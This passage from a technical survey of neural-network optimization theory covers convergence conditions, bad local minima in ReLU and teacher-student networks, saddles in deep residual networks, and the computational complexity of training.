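where F* is the minimum of F. At a critical point the left side is zero, so F = F* and the point is a global minimum. Along gradient flow F falls at the rate |∇F|², so the gap F − F* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). In the kernel argument F* = 0 and μ = 2κ.

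The inequality does not require convexity. For ½(ab − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the inequality holds in any region where a² + b² stays above a positive constant. It fails near the origin, which is a saddle point.

The inequality only needs to hold locally if training starts close to a solution. *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2024) uses the following theorem. Suppose the inequality holds with F* = 0 within distance R of the initial weights, and the initial loss is below μR²/4. Then the loss decays as e^(−μt), and the weights converge to a global minimum within that distance. The weights stay in this region because √F falls by at least √μ/2 per unit of distance travelled, so the loss would reach zero before they could leave.

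From (a, b) = (3, 0), for example, we can take R = 1 and μ = 8. The initial loss ½ is below μR²/4 = 2, so the theorem applies. From (1, 0), no R works because μR²/4 is at most about 0.03. Gradient flow still reaches ab = 1 from there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Quantities that training conserves can extend such a bound to almost all starting points. Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, studies conserved quantities that have the same form at every width, including infinite width, and reports using them with Stephen Zhang to prove convergence for linear networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the example with m linear units uses the factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, so that the output S is the average of uⱼvⱼ, and trains m times as fast. Then K² − 4S² stays constant, so K never falls below the square root of that constant. The constant is positive unless all units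 start with u = v or all start with u = −v. From every other start, the loss goes to zero exponentially at any width. K now grows from 2 to 2.83 at every width, so the weights still move noticeably in wide networks.

For deeper linear networks without a penalty, several proofs rely on a carefully chosen starting point. Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed that gradient descent started at identity matrices needs polynomially many iterations. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved exponential convergence to a global minimum if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, the initial matrices are approximately balanced, and the initial loss is below a threshold. The matrices are balanced when neighbouring layers satisfy Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ = WᵢWᵢᵀ, a property that gradient flow preserves.

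*Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2026) proves a related condition, an error bound, for deep linear networks with weight decay. Near the set of critical points, the distance from the weights to that set is at most a constant times |∇F|. If the inputs are orthonormal and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, this bound holds if and only if the penalty strength is not one of finitely many thresholds. Each distinct positive singular value y of the target has one threshold, c*(y), at which the non-zero solutions for y appear or disappear.

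In the smallest example, (ab − 1)² + c(a² + b²), c = 1 is an excluded value. The origin is then the only critical point, but along the line a = b the gradient shrinks with the cube of the distance to it. Gradient flow from a = b = 0.1 takes about 2,475 units of time to reach a = b = 0.01. If the target is 0.5 instead of 1, it takes about 2.3.

The error bound implies a local Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality around every critical point, with the objective's value at that point in place of F*. Training therefore converges exponentially once it is near a critical point, but that point may be a saddle or a local minimum that isn't global. With two weight matrices, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start, eventually at an exponential rate. With three or more, training can converge exponentially to the non-global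 minimum that weight decay creates at the origin.

### Infinitely many units

Wide networks can also be analysed without keeping the weights near their starting values. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) averages the outputs of m units instead of dividing their sum by √m. As m grows, the network becomes a probability distribution over possible units, and gradient flow moves this distribution. The network's output is linear in the distribution, so the objective is convex in it.

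Despite convexity, training can stop at a point that is not a global minimum, because it can only move units that already exist. Chizat and Bach show that a distribution is a global minimum exactly when it meets the polar and balance conditions for parallel networks. If no unit points in a direction that would lower the loss, training can stop with the polar condition violated, as in the two-point example.

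Their theorem prevents this by starting with units in every direction. It assumes the following.

- The loss is convex with a sufficiently smooth derivative.
- Each unit's output and its penalty are both positively homogeneous of degree 2 in the unit's weights. The output must be differentiable, with a locally Lipschitz derivative.
- The initial units lie in a bounded region and separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one. Every continuous path between the two spheres must meet the set of units. A uniform distribution on a sphere in between satisfies this, but no finite set of units does.
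- A technical condition excludes some pathological functions.

If the distribution converges as training continues, its limit is a global minimum over networks of every width. Training preserves the separation property because the units move continuously, so every direction always has some units. If the polar condition fails in some direction, the units there grow because of homogeneity, so the network cannot converge to a suboptimal point.

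A second version covers units such as sigmoids, whose output is an outgoing weight times a bounded function of the incoming weights. The outgoing weights can all start at zero if the initial incoming weights cover the whole space. This version also requires conditions on how the units behave when their incoming weights become very large, which Chizat and Bach could not verify in advance for the sigmoid.

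The ordinary ReLU does not satisfy the differentiability condition, so Chizat and Bach write each incoming weight as θ|θ| and fix the sign of each unit's output. Such a network can represent the same functions, but penalizing the sum of the θ² now penalizes the absolute values of the incoming weights, which is different from weight decay.

The theorem assumes that the distribution converges. Chizat and Bach consider a failure to converge unlikely but could not rule it out. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and no width at which a finite network comes within a given distance of the minimum. In the same year, Song Mei and colleagues proved a quantitative result for stochastic gradient descent with added noise, which reaches an approximate minimum because the noise spreads the units out.

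Chizat and Bach's experiments suggest that modest widths are often enough. When a ReLU network with four units generated the targets, training failed with 5 units but succeeded with 10 and 100. On several synthetic problems, training succeeded with slightly more units than the simplest solution required. Fixing the hidden weights on a grid and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of units needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

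### Very deep residual networks

If each of the L layers of a residual network adds only 1/L times its update to its input, the network approaches a differential equation as L grows, with depth as the time variable. Yiping Lu and colleagues, and later Zhiyan Ding and colleagues, extended the infinite-width result to this limit, again proving that the weights are optimal if they converge.

Barboni and colleagues prove convergence, rather than assuming it, by requiring a good initialization. Their proof uses the local theorem above and allows layers of any width. The constant μ depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix computed at each depth. Gradient flow converges to a global minimum if each layer starts with sufficiently many well-chosen units, which can be a finite number, and the initial loss is sufficiently small. The earlier kernel proofs for residual networks cannot be carried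 over because their convergence conditions depend on the depth.

The result is local, and saddles can exist outside the region it covers. The model also leaves out normalisation layers. For networks of finite depth, *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) proves that gradient descent converges exponentially to a global minimum with constant layer width and a smooth activation.

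Trained residual networks only partly match the continuous-depth model. In *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks*, Grimalt (2026) replaced each block of several trained image classifiers with up to 128 smaller steps using the same weights, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Interpolating between the weights of consecutive blocks lowered it by 8 to 23 points. Each block therefore behaves like its own differential equation, and the weights do not vary smoothly with depth. This violates the assumptions of theorems that require smooth variation, but Barboni and colleagues allow the weights to jump from one depth to the next.

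### General architectures outside the kernel regime

Wang's theorem covers transformers, convolutional networks and other residual architectures trained by full-batch gradient descent, without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. The loss is the squared error, and inputs and outputs both have dimension d.

- **Data.** The N inputs have a bounded joint probability density on a bounded region. The targets are arbitrary.
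- **Blocks.** Each block is an analytic function of its weights and its input. The block and its first derivatives grow at most polynomially with the weights, and so do their Lipschitz constants. Softmax attention, GELU, tanh and layer normalisation with a small constant in the denominator all qualify, but ReLU does not.
- **Rank.** Some layer before the output has more than Nd weights. For almost all weights in this layer and the later ones, there must be N inputs to the layer at which the derivatives of the Nd outputs with respect to the layer's weights are linearly independent. A transformer meets this condition if its last feedforward block has more than Nd hidden units.
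- **Local geometry.** There is a critical point W* such that ∇F(W)·(W − W*) ≥ −ρ|∇F(W)|² for some number ρ, wherever |∇F(W)| > ε and W lies within a distance R of W*. R depends on the start, the initial loss and ρ.
- **Start and learning rate.** The start must avoid a set of measure zero. The learning rate must be at most 1 and at most (2 − δ)/S, where δ is between 0 and 2 and S bounds the curvature of the loss in that region. Finitely many values in this range are excluded, and the scale of the blocks may need an arbitrarily small adjustment.

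The rank condition is the only one that restricts width, and it applies to a single layer. For 50,000 examples of dimension 3,072, that layer needs more than 153 million units.

Any continuously differentiable loss satisfies the local geometry condition with ρ = R/ε. But R then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and S can grow polynomially with R, so reaching a smaller gradient can require a much smaller learning rate.

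Under these assumptions, gradient descent reaches a point where |∇F| ≤ ε. This is not necessarily a global minimum. Until it gets there, each step multiplies the loss by at most

1 − η(1 − ηS/2)·2κₛ/N,

where η is the learning rate and κₛ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at step s. The theorem proves that κₛ is positive at every step, but not that it stays above a fixed positive number. If it does, the loss goes to zero exponentially, as in the kernel regime.

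A kernel that stays positive does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, as the earlier example of a single quadratic unit u·w² shows. Gradient flow takes the unit from u = −1 and w = 1 to a bad minimum with w = 0. Its kernel, w⁴ + 4u²w², starts at 5 and is positive at every finite time, but it tends to zero.

Wang also proves that every critical point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. But gradient descent can approach a critical point inside that set without entering the set, as the unit u·w² shows. Wang does not claim that training ends at a global minimum.

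### Saddles that flatten with depth

Depth can make a landscape without bad minima very slow to train on. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, presents an exactly solvable residual network, based on an analysis by Raphaël Barboni, whose loss is a function of one complex number z. It has no bad local minima, and at depth 8 it has eight global minima around a saddle at z = −8. The function

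F(z) = |(1 + z/L)ᴸ − 1|²

has these features. It is the squared error of L layers that each add z/L times their input to that input, when the first input and the target are both 1.

The squared gradient norm of F is 4|1 + z/L|^(2L−2) times F, so the only critical points are the L global minima, where F = 0, and z = −L, where F = 1. Near z = −L, the term (1 + z/L)ᴸ takes every small complex value, so some arbitrarily small moves lower F, which makes the point a saddle. F changes only at order L in the distance from this point, so the saddle is strict only when L = 2.

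All the minima lie at distance L from the saddle. Halfway to them, the loss is still almost the same as at the saddle.

| Depth L | Lowest loss halfway to the minima | Squared gradient divided by loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.00024 |
| 32 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last column is the largest μ for which the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality can hold there. Depth does little harm near z = 0, where each layer is close to the identity. For |z| ≤ 1 the ratio is at least 0.54 at every depth, so gradient flow that starts close enough to the minimum at 0 converges at a rate that does not depend on L.

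As L goes to infinity, F approaches |eᶻ − 1|² and the saddle moves to infinity. Every critical point of the limit is a global minimum, but the gradient still approaches zero as z goes to −∞. Gradient flow takes about 2.2 units of time to come within 0.1 of the minimum at 0 when it starts from z = −1, and about 11,000 when it starts from z = −10.

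## Which ordinary ReLU networks provably have bad local minima?

Nearly all ordinary ReLU networks provably have bad local minima. For any dataset that a linear model cannot fit exactly, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two or more units has them. This does not establish how often training ends at a bad minimum, and the best evidence on that comes from networks trained to imitate another network of known size.

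### All the data on the active side

For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 0, the best straight-line fit is the constant 1/3, which has loss ½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3. Two ReLU units with biases fit the data exactly, because max(x, 0) − 2max(x − 1, 0) equals 0, 1 and 0 at the three inputs.

The same network also has a bad local minimum. Let both units compute max(x + 1, 0), with output weights 1 and −1 and an output bias of 1/3. The units cancel, so the output is 1/3 everywhere. Both units are active on all three examples and stay active after any small change to the weights, so the outputs on the data still lie on a straight line. No line has a loss below 1/3.

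*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that this construction works for almost any dataset. The result requires squared loss, one output, at least two hidden units, distinct inputs, and labels that no linear model with a bias fits exactly. The activation can be a ReLU or any function with a positive slope for positive inputs and a different, non-negative slope for negative inputs. Even slopes of 1.001 and 1 are enough. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down gives infinitely many bad local minima.

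To prove that these minima are bad, Yun and colleagues construct a point with lower loss. They sort the examples by the linear model's prediction and cut the list between two different predictions. Two ReLU units facing opposite directions can reproduce the linear predictions, except that they raise every output above the cut by a small amount and lower every output below it by the same amount, or the reverse. The errors of a least-squares fit sum to zero, so if the errors below the cut have a nonzero sum, the errors above it have the opposite sum, and one of the two choices lowers the loss. With labels 0, 0 and 1, for example, a cut after the first input lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.065. With labels 0, 1 and 0, the linear predictions are all equal, so no cut exists and the proof needs a separate argument.

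Training can reach the bad minimum in the example, although the theorem does not establish that it reaches such minima in general. Near the bad minimum, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds with 1/3 in place of the global minimum loss, so gradient flow that starts close enough converges to a loss of 1/3. A common initialization, with zero biases and mean-zero inputs, starts outside this region because the values entering each unit sum to zero over the dataset, so no unit can be active on every example. Training could still move the network into the region later.

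However, this bad minimum does not lie in a bad valley. The two units cancel, so their output weights can shrink to zero together without changing the network's output. The path then continues as in the softplus example, and the loss falls from 1/3 to 0.

He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, extended the theorem to any depth, any number of outputs and any piecewise linear activation that is not linear. The loss can be any continuously differentiable function whose derivative is zero only where the prediction equals the label. Every hidden layer must be wider than the output, and the activation needs a kink where the slopes on the two sides do not add to zero. The slope condition excludes activations such as |t|, but it is unnecessary if the hidden layers are slightly wider. The construction copies the best linear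 model, so it does not apply when none exists, as with the cross-entropy loss on linearly separable classes.

All these minima have the same training loss as the best linear model, so a network with a lower training loss is not at one of them, although it may be at another kind of bad minimum. He et al. and Yun et al. prove only that these minima exist.

Bad local minima can also occur without the ReLU's kink. Yun and colleagues place the labels 0, 1 and 0 on three equally spaced points of a line in the plane and use two hidden units. With sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, this network has a local minimum with loss 1/3 and a global minimum with loss zero. This is a single counterexample for smooth activations, whereas the ReLU theorem covers almost every dataset.

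### Imitating a network of known size

In the standard teacher-student problem, the teacher computes Σ max(vᵢ·x, 0) over k units and the student computes Σ max(wᵢ·x, 0) over n units, with no biases and every output weight equal to 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the teacher's vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs, taken over the input distribution rather than a finite dataset. If n ≥ k, the student can copy the teacher, so the minimum loss is zero.

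The previous construction fails in this setting because each unit is active on exactly half of all inputs. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that bad minima still exist.

1. They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished, at a point with loss clearly above zero.
2. Using exact arithmetic, they found an upper bound ε on the size of the gradient there, a lower bound μ > 0 on the Hessian's eigenvalues, and an upper bound B on the third derivatives nearby.
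3. Moving a distance t from the point then changes the loss by at least −εt + μt²/2 − Bt³/6. When ε is tiny, this is positive on a small sphere around the point, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum.
4. The loss cannot fall to zero within such a short distance, so the minimum is bad.

For k = 6, the sphere has a radius of about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is at least 0.025. The proof covers n = k for k from 6 to 20, and students one unit wider than the teacher for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19. The minima persist in any larger input dimension, and in high dimensions they exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian vectors. Below six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

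Training often ends at these minima. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths and counted the runs that ended at a verified bad minimum.

| Teacher units | Student of the same width | One unit wider | Two units wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

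These bad local minima still have fairly low loss, averaging 0.025 for k = 6 and 0.033 for k = 20. Always predicting the average target would give losses of about 1.02 and 3.41, so a student network stuck at one of these minima has still removed about 98% of the error for k = 6 and 99% for k = 20.

### Why a reversed unit stays reversed

At the bad minimum for k = 6, five student units each nearly match one teacher unit. The sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher vector, with a component of −0.60 along it.

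The identity max(z, 0) = ½z + ½|z| helps explain why this point is stable. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* shows that it splits the loss into two parts. One measures how well the absolute values ½|wᵢ·x| match the teacher's, and the other is ⅛|Σwᵢ − Σvᵢ|². Reversing one unit of a perfect copy, from v to −v, leaves the first part unchanged because |−v·x| = |v·x|. But it moves the sum of the vectors by 2, so the loss becomes ½.

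The other five units compensate by each gaining a component of 0.31 along the abandoned direction. This brings the sum almost back to the teacher's and reduces the second part of the loss to about 0.0005. These units now match their own teacher units less well, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss of 0.025. Because the linear error is almost gone, little remains to push the reversed unit back.

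In April 2026, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* developed this picture into a theory of families of minima. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products of the student's vectors with each other and with the teacher's. The theory assumes that the reversed units all behave like one another, and that the remaining units do as well. For n = k, the conditions for a stationary point then reduce to 11 equations, whatever the input dimension. Their solutions form families, one for each number of reversed units, and each family has its own loss. The predicted losses match those at which 10,000 simulated training runs stopped.

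The minima attract gradient flow, and they also attract stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples at every step if the learning rate is small enough.

### One or two extra units

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the benefit of a slightly wider student. A unit w at a bad minimum can be split into two units, αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. The output does not change and the gradient is still zero, but the two copies can now move in opposite directions, z and −z, which leaves the output the same to first order. To second order, the loss changes in proportion to zᵀHz, where the matrix H measures the curvature at that unit. If H has a negative eigenvalue, some z lowers the loss, so the bad minimum has become a saddle.

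They prove that at least one unit has such a negative eigenvalue whenever n ≤ k and the lengths of the student's vectors add up to at most k. They could not prove that every bad minimum meets this condition on the lengths, so they checked it by running gradient descent hundreds of times at widths from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and every unit had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any unit would have created a saddle. The theorem does not cover new bad minima that the wider network might have.

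*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), by Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field, shows that adding two units removes several infinite families of symmetric bad minima and creates no new ones. For one of the families, a single extra unit is enough.

The April 2026 theory gives a less tidy picture. The table shows where its 10,000 runs ended for a teacher with 17 units.

| Reversed units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
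|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one unit removes the family with a single reversed unit, and solving the equations for 18 student units gives no stable solution of that kind. Families with two or more reversed units remain. In these, the extra unit takes part in the compensation, so they are not 17-unit minima with an idle unit added and cannot be found by an argument about splitting. The columns for 17 and 18 units do not add up to 100% because some runs ended elsewhere, and the 18-unit student also has solutions with five and six reversed units.

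The few runs that got stuck with two extra units are hard to reconcile with the 2022 theorem. They may have reached minima outside its symmetric families, or they may not have finished converging. The share of runs that get stuck also varies between experiments. A second table in the same paper gives success rates of 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for ordinary gradient descent at the same three widths, and 99.48% for the widest student when the output weights are trained too. With one extra unit, Safran and Shamir found only 21% of runs stuck, compared with about 41% in the table above. In all the experiments, a student as wide as its teacher usually gets stuck at this size, and one or two extra units help a great deal.

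Extra units make the loss less regular near the global minima, however. Safran and colleagues show that when n = k there are k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the units, and the loss is strongly convex around each. When n > k, the global minima form continuous families, and the loss is not locally convex around any of them where no unit is zero. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality also fails arbitrarily close to them. Suppose two student units ½v + εu and ½v − εu share one teacher unit v, with u perpendicular to v. The loss is of order ε³ and the squared gradient is of order ε⁴, so the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss tends to zero as ε does. Proofs of exponential convergence that rely on this inequality therefore do not apply, although training succeeds more often with extra units.

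### Plateaus inherited from narrower networks

Splitting a unit creates a flat set of stationary points, because the copies can share the original output weight in any proportion. In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (June 2026), Ding, Li and Sun worked out which points of such a plateau are minima for smooth activations, squared loss and a finite dataset.

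Suppose a unit at a bad local minimum splits into two copies with the same incoming weights, and the copies receive shares λ and 1 − λ of the output weight. The shares can be negative or greater than 1. Moving the incoming weights of the first copy by (1 − λ)z and those of the second by −λz leaves the output the same to first order. To second order, the loss changes by

½λ(1 − λ)zᵀHz,

where H sums, over the examples, the error times the output weight times the activation's second derivative times the matrix xxᵀ. The sign of this expression decides the type of each point.

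- If H is positive definite, the points with 0 < λ < 1 are bad local minima and all the others are saddles.
- If H is negative definite, the points with λ < 0 or λ > 1 are bad local minima and all the others are saddles.
- If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point is a saddle.

When a unit is split into more than two copies, the minima in the first case are the points where all shares are positive. In the second case, they are the points where exactly one share is positive and the rest are negative. Splitting a unit at a saddle gives only saddles.

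In the first two cases, one can move along the plateau from a bad minimum to a saddle and descend from there. A wider network can therefore keep a bad minimum of a narrower one and still have a path out of it. These theorems describe the loss surface near the plateau but do not establish how often training stops there.

The same reasoning fits the ReLU results. Safran and colleagues give both copies positive shares, so a minimum can survive splitting only if H has no negative eigenvalue, and H had one for every unit they examined. At the bad minimum in the 0, 1, 0 example, the units have no curvature on the data. All the copies stay active on every data point however the units are split, so the whole plateau consists of bad minima.

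Curvature also explains why, for one three-unit teacher, a bad local minimum persists no matter how wide the student is. The teacher's vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. At the bad minimum of a three-unit student, the curvature at one unit is positive, so splitting that unit into any number of copies still leaves a local minimum. The proof establishes that these minima exist but does not analyze training.

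### Adding a linear skip connection

The October 2026 paper that constructed this teacher also shows how a change of architecture can remove such minima. It gives both the teacher and the student a linear skip connection, a term b·x added directly to the output. The student learns its own vector b along with its other weights.

The skip connection can cancel any mismatch between the sums of the vectors, so only the absolute-value part of the loss remains. A reversed unit then adds no loss, because max(−v·x, 0) + v·x = max(v·x, 0). The main theorem states that if the teacher's output weights are positive, its vectors lie in a plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, then every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

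The proof treats each vector in the plane as a line through the origin, since |w·x| is the same for w and −w. At a bad minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the origin. That is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher. If the widths are equal, the proof shows that the loss curves downwards in some direction.

The theorem does not cover the teachers that Safran and Shamir studied, because their six or more perpendicular vectors cannot all lie in a plane. The paper conjectures that the planar condition is unnecessary. It also leaves open whether bad minima exist where some of the student's output weights are negative. For a finite dataset, the theorem excludes only bad minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance, and that distance determines how closely the inputs must resemble a Gaussian sample. The theorem concerns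 only the landscape and does not prove that gradient descent converges.

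## How hard is it to find a global minimum, or to check one, in the worst case?

Bad minima can trap gradient descent, but another algorithm might avoid them. Complexity theory studies whether any algorithm can train every network of a given kind in reasonable time. It turns training into a yes-or-no question: given an architecture, a dataset and a number γ, are there weights whose loss is at most γ? An algorithm that finds a global minimum also answers this question, so training is at least as hard as answering it.

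An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that efficient algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. These labels describe the worst case, so an NP-hard training problem may still be easy on the datasets that people use.

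### Finding a global minimum

In the classic 1988 paper *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can classify a set of examples correctly. Each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of a plane its input lies. The width is fixed at two, while the numbers of inputs and examples grow.

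Their proof turns set splitting, an NP-complete problem, into a training set. In set splitting, the task is to divide items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely inside one group. Suppose there are three items and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The points for the items, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), become negative examples. The origin and the points for the subsets, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), become positive examples. The two hidden units must cut off all the negative points without cutting off a positive one. A plane that cuts off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) from the origin also cuts off (1,1,0), so the items whose points one unit cuts off cannot include a whole subset. Here one unit can cut off the points for items 1 and 3 and the other the point for item 2, which solves the splitting problem. Six further examples in three extra dimensions rule out other ways of using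 the output unit.

Changing the network can make training easier. Training is still NP-complete if the output unit computes whether exactly one of the two hidden units is active, but a single unit that also receives all products of pairs of inputs can classify the same data, and linear programming trains it efficiently. However, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest adequate ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard.

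Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) gave a search algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. It tries every combination of activation patterns and output signs and solves a convex problem for each. With k units, d inputs and N training examples, there are about 2ᵏNᵈᵏ combinations. The running time is polynomial in N when d and k are fixed, but 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten units already give about 10⁶³ combinations.

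Fixing only the input dimension or only the width is not enough to make training easy. When the input dimension grows, training even a single ReLU is NP-hard, although deciding whether one ReLU can fit the data exactly is easy. When the input dimension is fixed at two and the width grows, deciding whether the network can fit the data exactly is NP-hard, as Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*. Their proof uses a "levee", a strip of height 1 across the plane that four ReLUs can form. They place data points so that the strip can fit them in only a few directions, and each direction encodes one choice in a logic problem. Since the question is whether the loss can be zero, the theorem also rules out efficient algorithms that guarantee a loss within any fixed factor of the minimum, unless P = NP.

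This does not contradict the polynomial-time convex program for data of fixed rank, because that program includes weight decay and may need as many units as there are examples. A network that wide can fit any consistent dataset, so the question Froese and Hertrich study is hard only for narrower networks.

*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) extends the search for a global minimum to constant-size networks with several hidden layers and outputs, provided that each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. Any constant-size ReLU network can be converted into a larger one of the same depth that meets this condition and can represent every function the original can. No one yet knows whether every constant-size ReLU network can be trained efficiently without enlarging it.

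A second output makes the problem harder in a different way. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that training is among the hardest problems in this class, even with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Their proof depends on the networks lacking some of the connections between layers. With all connections present and squared loss, the singular value decomposition finds the best linear network directly.

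Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, show that training ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs is ∃ℝ-complete even when no connections are missing. They also show that some datasets with rational entries can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. For these datasets, nobody can prove that an exact fit exists by writing down its weights as fractions, which explains why the problem may lie outside NP.

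| Network | Held fixed | Deciding whether a given loss is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden threshold units, one threshold output | width | NP-complete |
| One ReLU | width | NP-hard |
| One hidden ReLU layer, one output | width and input dimension | polynomial in N |
| One hidden ReLU layer, one output | input dimension of 2 | NP-complete |
| One hidden ReLU layer, two outputs | input dimension of 2 | ∃ℝ-complete |
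| Fully connected linear network, squared loss | nothing | efficient |

For activations that involve exponentials, such as the sigmoid, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the question might even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case.

Computers store weights with limited precision, so Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study how these results change when the weights must be fractions whose length is polynomial in the input size. Training is then NP-complete for ReLU networks of any depth. For deep networks with a polynomial activation of degree 2 or more, it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. This is because squaring doubles the number of digits at every layer, while a ReLU layer only adds some. Starting from 3, fifty squarings give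 a number with about 10¹⁵ digits. The hardness result for polynomial activations uses an unusual loss that depends on a single bit of the output, and Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove a somewhat weaker result for a standard loss.

### Certifying a global minimum

Proving that a point is a global minimum requires showing that no other weights give a lower loss, whereas one better set of weights is enough to disprove it. A loss of zero is sufficient proof, and for deep linear networks with squared loss, the rank test determines whether any critical point is a global minimum. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, weight decay and enough units, the optimality conditions of the convex program can be checked in polynomial time if the data have fixed rank. The polar condition covers many more networks, but checking it is itself a non-convex problem.

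Some global minima of narrow ReLU networks without weight decay probably have no short certificate that a computer could check efficiently, even when the networks have only two inputs. Deciding whether such a network can fit a dataset exactly is NP-complete. With one output and squared loss, a global minimum with rational weights of polynomial length always exists, because each combination of activation patterns leaves a convex quadratic problem with linear constraints. If every global minimum had a short certificate, one could prove that no weights fit a dataset exactly by presenting a global minimum with positive loss and its certificate. Every "no" answer to an NP-complete question would then have a short proof, as every "yes" answer does. That would mean NP = coNP, which complexity theorists do not expect to be true.

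### Checking for a local minimum

Checking whether a point is a local minimum can also be intractable, even though it involves only the point's immediate surroundings. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) cites a 1987 proof by Murty and Kabadi that the task is coNP-complete for polynomials of degree four, so deciding whether a point is *not* a local minimum is NP-complete.

A polynomial of the form

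q(x) = Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ²

shows where the difficulty comes from. At the origin its gradient and Hessian are both zero, so neither helps. Writing zᵢ = xᵢ² gives q = zᵀMz, where z can be any vector without negative entries. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when zᵀMz ≥ 0 for all such z. A matrix M with this property is called copositive. For x⁴ + y⁴ − 2ax²y² the property holds if a ≤ 1 and fails if a > 1, when the function falls along x = y. With n variables, the only direction of descent may involve any subset of them, and there are 2ⁿ subsets.

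In smooth networks, this problem arises only at degenerate points, where second derivatives are inconclusive. In ReLU networks, kinks can make even the first-order test difficult. When an example lies exactly on a unit's activation boundary, a small change in the weights can make the unit active or inactive on that example, so M such examples can divide the nearby parameter space into as many as 2ᴹ regions with different gradients. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* proves that the first-order test is coNP-hard for some ReLU losses.

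Fully connected networks with one hidden layer are easier. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) gives a local optimality test for them that treats each unit separately instead of visiting every region. Its final step can take time exponential only in the number of certain inequality constraints, and few of these arose in the experiments.

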